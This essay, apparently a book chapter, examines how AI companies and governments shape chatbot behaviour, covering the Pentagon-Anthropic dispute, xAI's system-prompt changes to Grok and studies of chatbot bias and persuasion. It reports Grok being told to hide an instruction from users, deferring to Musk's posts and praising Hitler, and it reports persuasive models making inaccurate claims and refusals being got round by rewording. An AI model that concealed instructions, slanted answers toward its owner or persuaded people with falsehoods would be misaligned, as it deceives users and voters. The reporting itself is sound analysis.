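In 1924 Russell thought that Parliament's control of the British army was becoming obsolete. That control had depended partly on the army's need for regular funding from Parliament. The US Constitution also gives Congress control of military funding, and forbids it to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Congress could have attached a condition about AI to the military's budget. Judge Lin's account of the dispute mentions congressional committees mostly as recipients of letters from Hegseth, in which he did not say what milder measures he had considered.

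Until late 2025 Anthropic wrote the terms for military use of Claude, and the military decided day by day what to do with it. In January Hegseth began to dictate terms to anyone who wanted to sell AI to his department. From March judges decided how far he could punish a company that refused, but not whether the United States should have autonomous weapons or use AI to watch its citizens. Anthropic could not at any point have stopped an operation already using Claude.

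This case matches Russell's fear only in part. Congress had little influence, as he feared, but an elected president and his appointee had bypassed it without help from rebellious officers or arms manufacturers. Anthropic, which made the technology, opposed them, and Russell did not expect that either.

Resisting could be expensive. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. It could afford to sue, but a smaller company might have given in. This case doesn't show how often suppliers give in, because those that accept the government's terms have no reason to go to court, and so there is no judge's order for the public to read.

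The court papers do not show what Claude did in the Maduro operation, or whether the department has ever used any company's AI for either of the purposes Anthropic refused. Anthropic may not know, because it cannot see the department's prompts.

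## Grok and the persuasive power of chatbots

Anthropic trained Claude but could not see what the Pentagon did with it. Elon Musk has more control over xAI's chatbot, Grok, because he also controls the social network where many people use it. He bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. xAI took over X in March 2025, and both became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, early in 2026.

An X user who doubts a post can tag Grok in a reply and ask whether it is true, and everyone who reads the thread sees the answer. By the spring of 2025 users were trying to settle arguments this way, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Musk's companies decide which posts people see first and also supply the chatbot that judges them. Because Grok searches X for information, the posts can influence its answers. Users can still check claims with sources independent of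 Musk, but asking Grok takes less effort.

### How a company can change the answers

The quickest method is to edit the system prompt, written instructions that the company puts before every conversation and users normally do not see. An engineer can rewrite it in minutes without changing the model.

Further training takes longer than changing a chatbot's written instructions. After a model has learned from a huge collection of text, its developer shows it examples of good answers or rewards the answers that raters prefer. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) describes research in which models reflected a wide range of opinions after the first stage but leaned libertarian and progressive after some kinds of further training. Further training leaves no written instruction for outsiders to find, so they can detect a slant only by asking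 the model many questions.

A company can also influence which websites its chatbot consults. A chatbot that reads a campaign group's website before answering may sound partisan even if nobody told it to be. Users can check this when the chatbot lists its sources.

### What xAI changed, and what it said

In February 2025, X users discovered that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without approval.

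On 14 May Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Musk had often posted about the subject. xAI again blamed an unauthorized change. It promised to publish the prompt, prevent employees from changing it on their own and monitor Grok constantly.

After Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", xAI officially changed the chatbot's instructions on the first weekend of July. The company told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to mention this to users. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* reports that Grok criticized "antisemitic myths" about Jewish control of Hollywood before the update, but afterwards linked Jewish executives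 to subversive themes in films.

Within days, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed an outdated instruction that had made Grok mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. If that is right, the worst answers came partly from what users had posted on X.

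A new version, Grok 4, came out the same week, and users noticed that it looked up Musk's posts before answering contentious questions. xAI said the model knew who had made it and tried to match the company's views. The Decoder (2025) quotes the revised prompt, which told Grok to rely on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. The searches for Musk's posts may have been an example of the unintended epistemic interference that Hadshar describes.

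Later that year Grok praised Musk extravagantly, at one point comparing him favourably to religious figures. In February 2026 Musk celebrated version 4.20 for denying that the United States was on stolen land. Dagens' *Elon Musk boasts Grok denies US was built on stolen land* reports that Grok gave nearly the opposite answer when someone phrased the question differently.

Outsiders cannot check whether xAI was right to blame individual employees for the episodes of February and May. If it was right, a single employee with the right access could change what millions of people read. Publishing the prompt was a real improvement, but outsiders still cannot see what happens in training.

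### Did Grok's politics move?

The New York Times tested the effect of the prompts by asking Grok 41 political questions from a survey organization under the instructions xAI had used at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). According to FlowingData (2025), the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right by 11 July 2025, especially those on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Further changes then brought Grok closer to neutral (Digital Watch, *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*).

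So the prompt affected Grok's answers, but only crudely. Other tests from that summer suggest that those answers were still far from Musk's opinions. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge AI models' answers to contentious questions, and the respondents rated Grok the most left-wing, according to Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, from the AI software testing company Promptfoo, placed Grok 4 to the right of most rivals but still left of centre. Grok 4 was also harsher on Musk's companies than any other model in the test.

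A very different result appeared in October 2026, after the research studio Convovo asked models which candidate to vote for in nearly 500 American races and told them to name one. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92 per cent of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97 per cent. Grok cited posts on X in 41 per cent of its answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent. OpenAI's model relied more on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

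A forced choice exaggerates small leanings. A model that slightly preferred the Republican in every race would name a Republican every time, just as a model with a strong preference would. Convovo also used the version of each model that software developers pay to use. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps at first refused to recommend anyone, though Tapan Parikh, who led the study, said simple rewording got around the refusal. The result is better evidence of which way the models lean than of how strongly they lean or what most users see.

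### Other companies, and states

Chatbots other than Grok also have a political slant. In June 2026 The Washington Post asked several models political questions, limited each answer to 30 words and had a reporter score the arguments. Mediaite reported the resulting percentages in *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

| Model's maker | Only left-leaning arguments | Only right-leaning arguments | Both |
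|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab (marketed as conservative) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| xAI | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google | 7% | 0% | 93% |

OpenAI's own measurements are very different. It told Fox News, in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses showed detectable political bias. Most real conversations are not about politics, whereas the Post asked only political questions, and a 30-word answer has little room for more than one view. Hall told the Post that most political questions require values as well as facts, so two honest people could score the same answer differently.

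The left-leaning answers probably come more from training data and raters' preferences than from any executive's orders, but users receive the slant whether or not anyone intended it. A government can also pressure companies to change their models' answers. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools", which leaves officials to decide what neutral means.

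Governments can also influence models through the text they learn from. In 2025 Hannah Waight and colleagues found large amounts of Chinese state propaganda in openly available Chinese training data, and found that commercial models had memorized its stock phrases. When the researchers trained a freely available model further on such propaganda, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. Commercial models also answered more favourably about them in Chinese than in English. That difference might reflect how Chinese speakers write, but the training experiment suggests that the propaganda itself has an effect. A state that censors other writing and publishes a lot of its own can therefore influence foreign chatbots without the companies' consent.

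Chatbots that search the web can pick up propaganda much faster. In late October 2026, a video that was probably altered with AI falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual misconduct. The video had the hallmarks of a Russian campaign. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when a monitoring group tested them. After fact-checkers had widely debunked it, the same tools cited them.

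### How persuasive are chatbots?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the model tried to persuade them. Their ratings moved by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message, and between 36 and 42 per cent of its effect remained a month later.

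Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while giving it personal details about the participant added less than one point. In his warning about propaganda, Amodei imagines models that have known a person for years. The models in this study had only a short profile, so the study does not settle whether he is right.

Training after the first stage affected persuasiveness more than model size did. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model built with a hundred times as much computing power would gain only 3.2 points. They also made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o by having another model pick the best of several replies. A group without a large data centre could do the same, which makes it less likely that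 a few big companies will control persuasive AI, but also means that extremists could build it.

The most persuasive models were often the least accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start, but nearly 30 per cent of the claims would be inaccurate. The false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to invent information was no more convincing than one that was not. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

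*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' preferences during real elections. In 2024, the researchers randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Preferences moved by nearly 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and about a third of that shift remained more than a month later. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the shift was around 10 points. When the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 per cent in Poland. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to be truthful.

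*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people, which the research above did not do. Its four experiments had 6,923 participants, who did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives effects in percentage points, compared with a chat about something other than politics.

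| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. In another experiment, each participant could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

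Participants' suspicion that a chatbot had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate, and inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones. The accuracy of persuasive AI therefore depends mostly on the companies that train it and the people who give it instructions.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

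### The sceptics' case

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The British experiments had a similar result for tailoring, but found that conversation did increase persuasion. Their result on conversation deserves more weight because their sample was much larger, though the participants and topics also differed.

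A better objection is that people may give chatbots less attention outside a study. Participants in the 2026 study talked about policy for a median of 14 minutes because they were paid to. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that people outside a survey can ignore a chatbot, and that they also hear many competing messages. They estimate that political advertising shifts votes by less than one percentage point.

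The number of people who have such conversations matters as much as the effect of each one. In October 2026 only 8 per cent of American adults told pollsters that they were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Suppose every one of them moved 3 points towards the same candidate, as in the American experiment. The average across all adults would be

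0.08 × 3 = 0.24 points,

and a month later about 0.08 points. If half of all adults had such conversations and moved by 10 points, as in Canada and Poland, the average would be 5 points. (These are points on a scale of preference, and a small change in preference often changes no vote.) Regular use might also keep an effect alive that a single conversation would not, but nobody has tested this.

Rival chatbots may cancel out each other's influence on average opinion. If Grok moved its users 3 points to the right and ChatGPT moved the same number of users 3 points to the left, the average would not change, but the two groups would end up 6 points further apart. If 70 per cent of people used one chatbot and 30 per cent the other, the average would move by 1.2 points. Campaigns also differ in how much they use AI. In a March 2026 survey of political consultants, 64 per cent of Republicans and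 49 per cent of Democrats used it daily in their work, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Those figures cover all kinds of work, and persuasion may be a small part of it.

Hackenburg and colleagues add that if both sides rent their chatbots from the same few companies, equal access does not remove those companies' power. A company could still decide which positions its chatbot will argue for.

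### The midterms of 2026

The 2026 campaign produced better evidence of chatbots' mistakes than of their power to persuade. Researchers for a democracy nonprofit put voters' questions to seven popular AI tools, not including Grok. In October, 13.9 per cent of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter into a mistake such as missing a deadline. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that Claude was wrong or out of date on one in three voting questions, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off in the developer version the researchers used. The researchers said they had compared it with the ordinary website and found similar results. A wrong deadline can keep somebody from voting without changing their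 opinion, and a company's indifference could do as much damage here as its politics.

Campaigns also used AI to text voters, sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). To find out whether the texts worked, a campaign would have to withhold them from some voters at random and compare the two groups' turnout and votes. Few campaigns want to neglect voters on purpose. The study of the Russian channel NTV could measure its effect on votes because old transmitters happened to reach some voters and not others. A similar comparison is hard for chatbots because nearly every American can open any of them, and nobody has yet shown that they decided an election.

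### Do people think it is propaganda?

Russell wrote in *Icarus* that broadcasting would probably become very potent once people were satisfied that it was not propaganda. Chatbots do not yet meet that condition. Westwood, who runs a research centre on polarization at Dartmouth College, says that neither Democrats nor Republicans trust AI to be neutral, and that they are "keeping it at arm's length from their votes" (quoted in The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*).

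The few people who do ask chatbots about elections seem to trust them more. Pew Research Center found that 71 per cent of these users used a chatbot to check things they had heard elsewhere, much as people on X use Grok, and 40 per cent wanted suggestions on how to vote.

Russell's condition seems to matter less than he thought once a conversation has begun. Participants in the election experiments of Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but it still shifted their views, according to Nature Asia (2025). Hackenburg and colleagues note that studies have not found that labeling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive. Jillian Fisher and colleagues at the University of Washington had about 300 Democrats and Republicans discuss obscure political topics with a chatbot, which had a hidden liberal or conservative slant for some participants. After a few exchanges,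 members of both parties tended to lean the way the slanted chatbot did. Most participants had no settled opinion on these topics, so the result may not carry over to abortion or taxes.

Russell's remark therefore describes how people choose which chatbot to ask better than it describes what happens afterward. Distrust keeps most voters from starting a conversation with the chatbot. Hungarian voters saw the government's propaganda whether they trusted it or not, and the media researcher Ágnes Urbán suggests in an interview with Teczár (2026), *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective*, that it mobilized those who saw through it. xAI advertises Grok as the only "non-woke" AI, which warns off many of the people Musk might want to convert. A slanted chatbot that people regarded as neutral would probably reach more of them.
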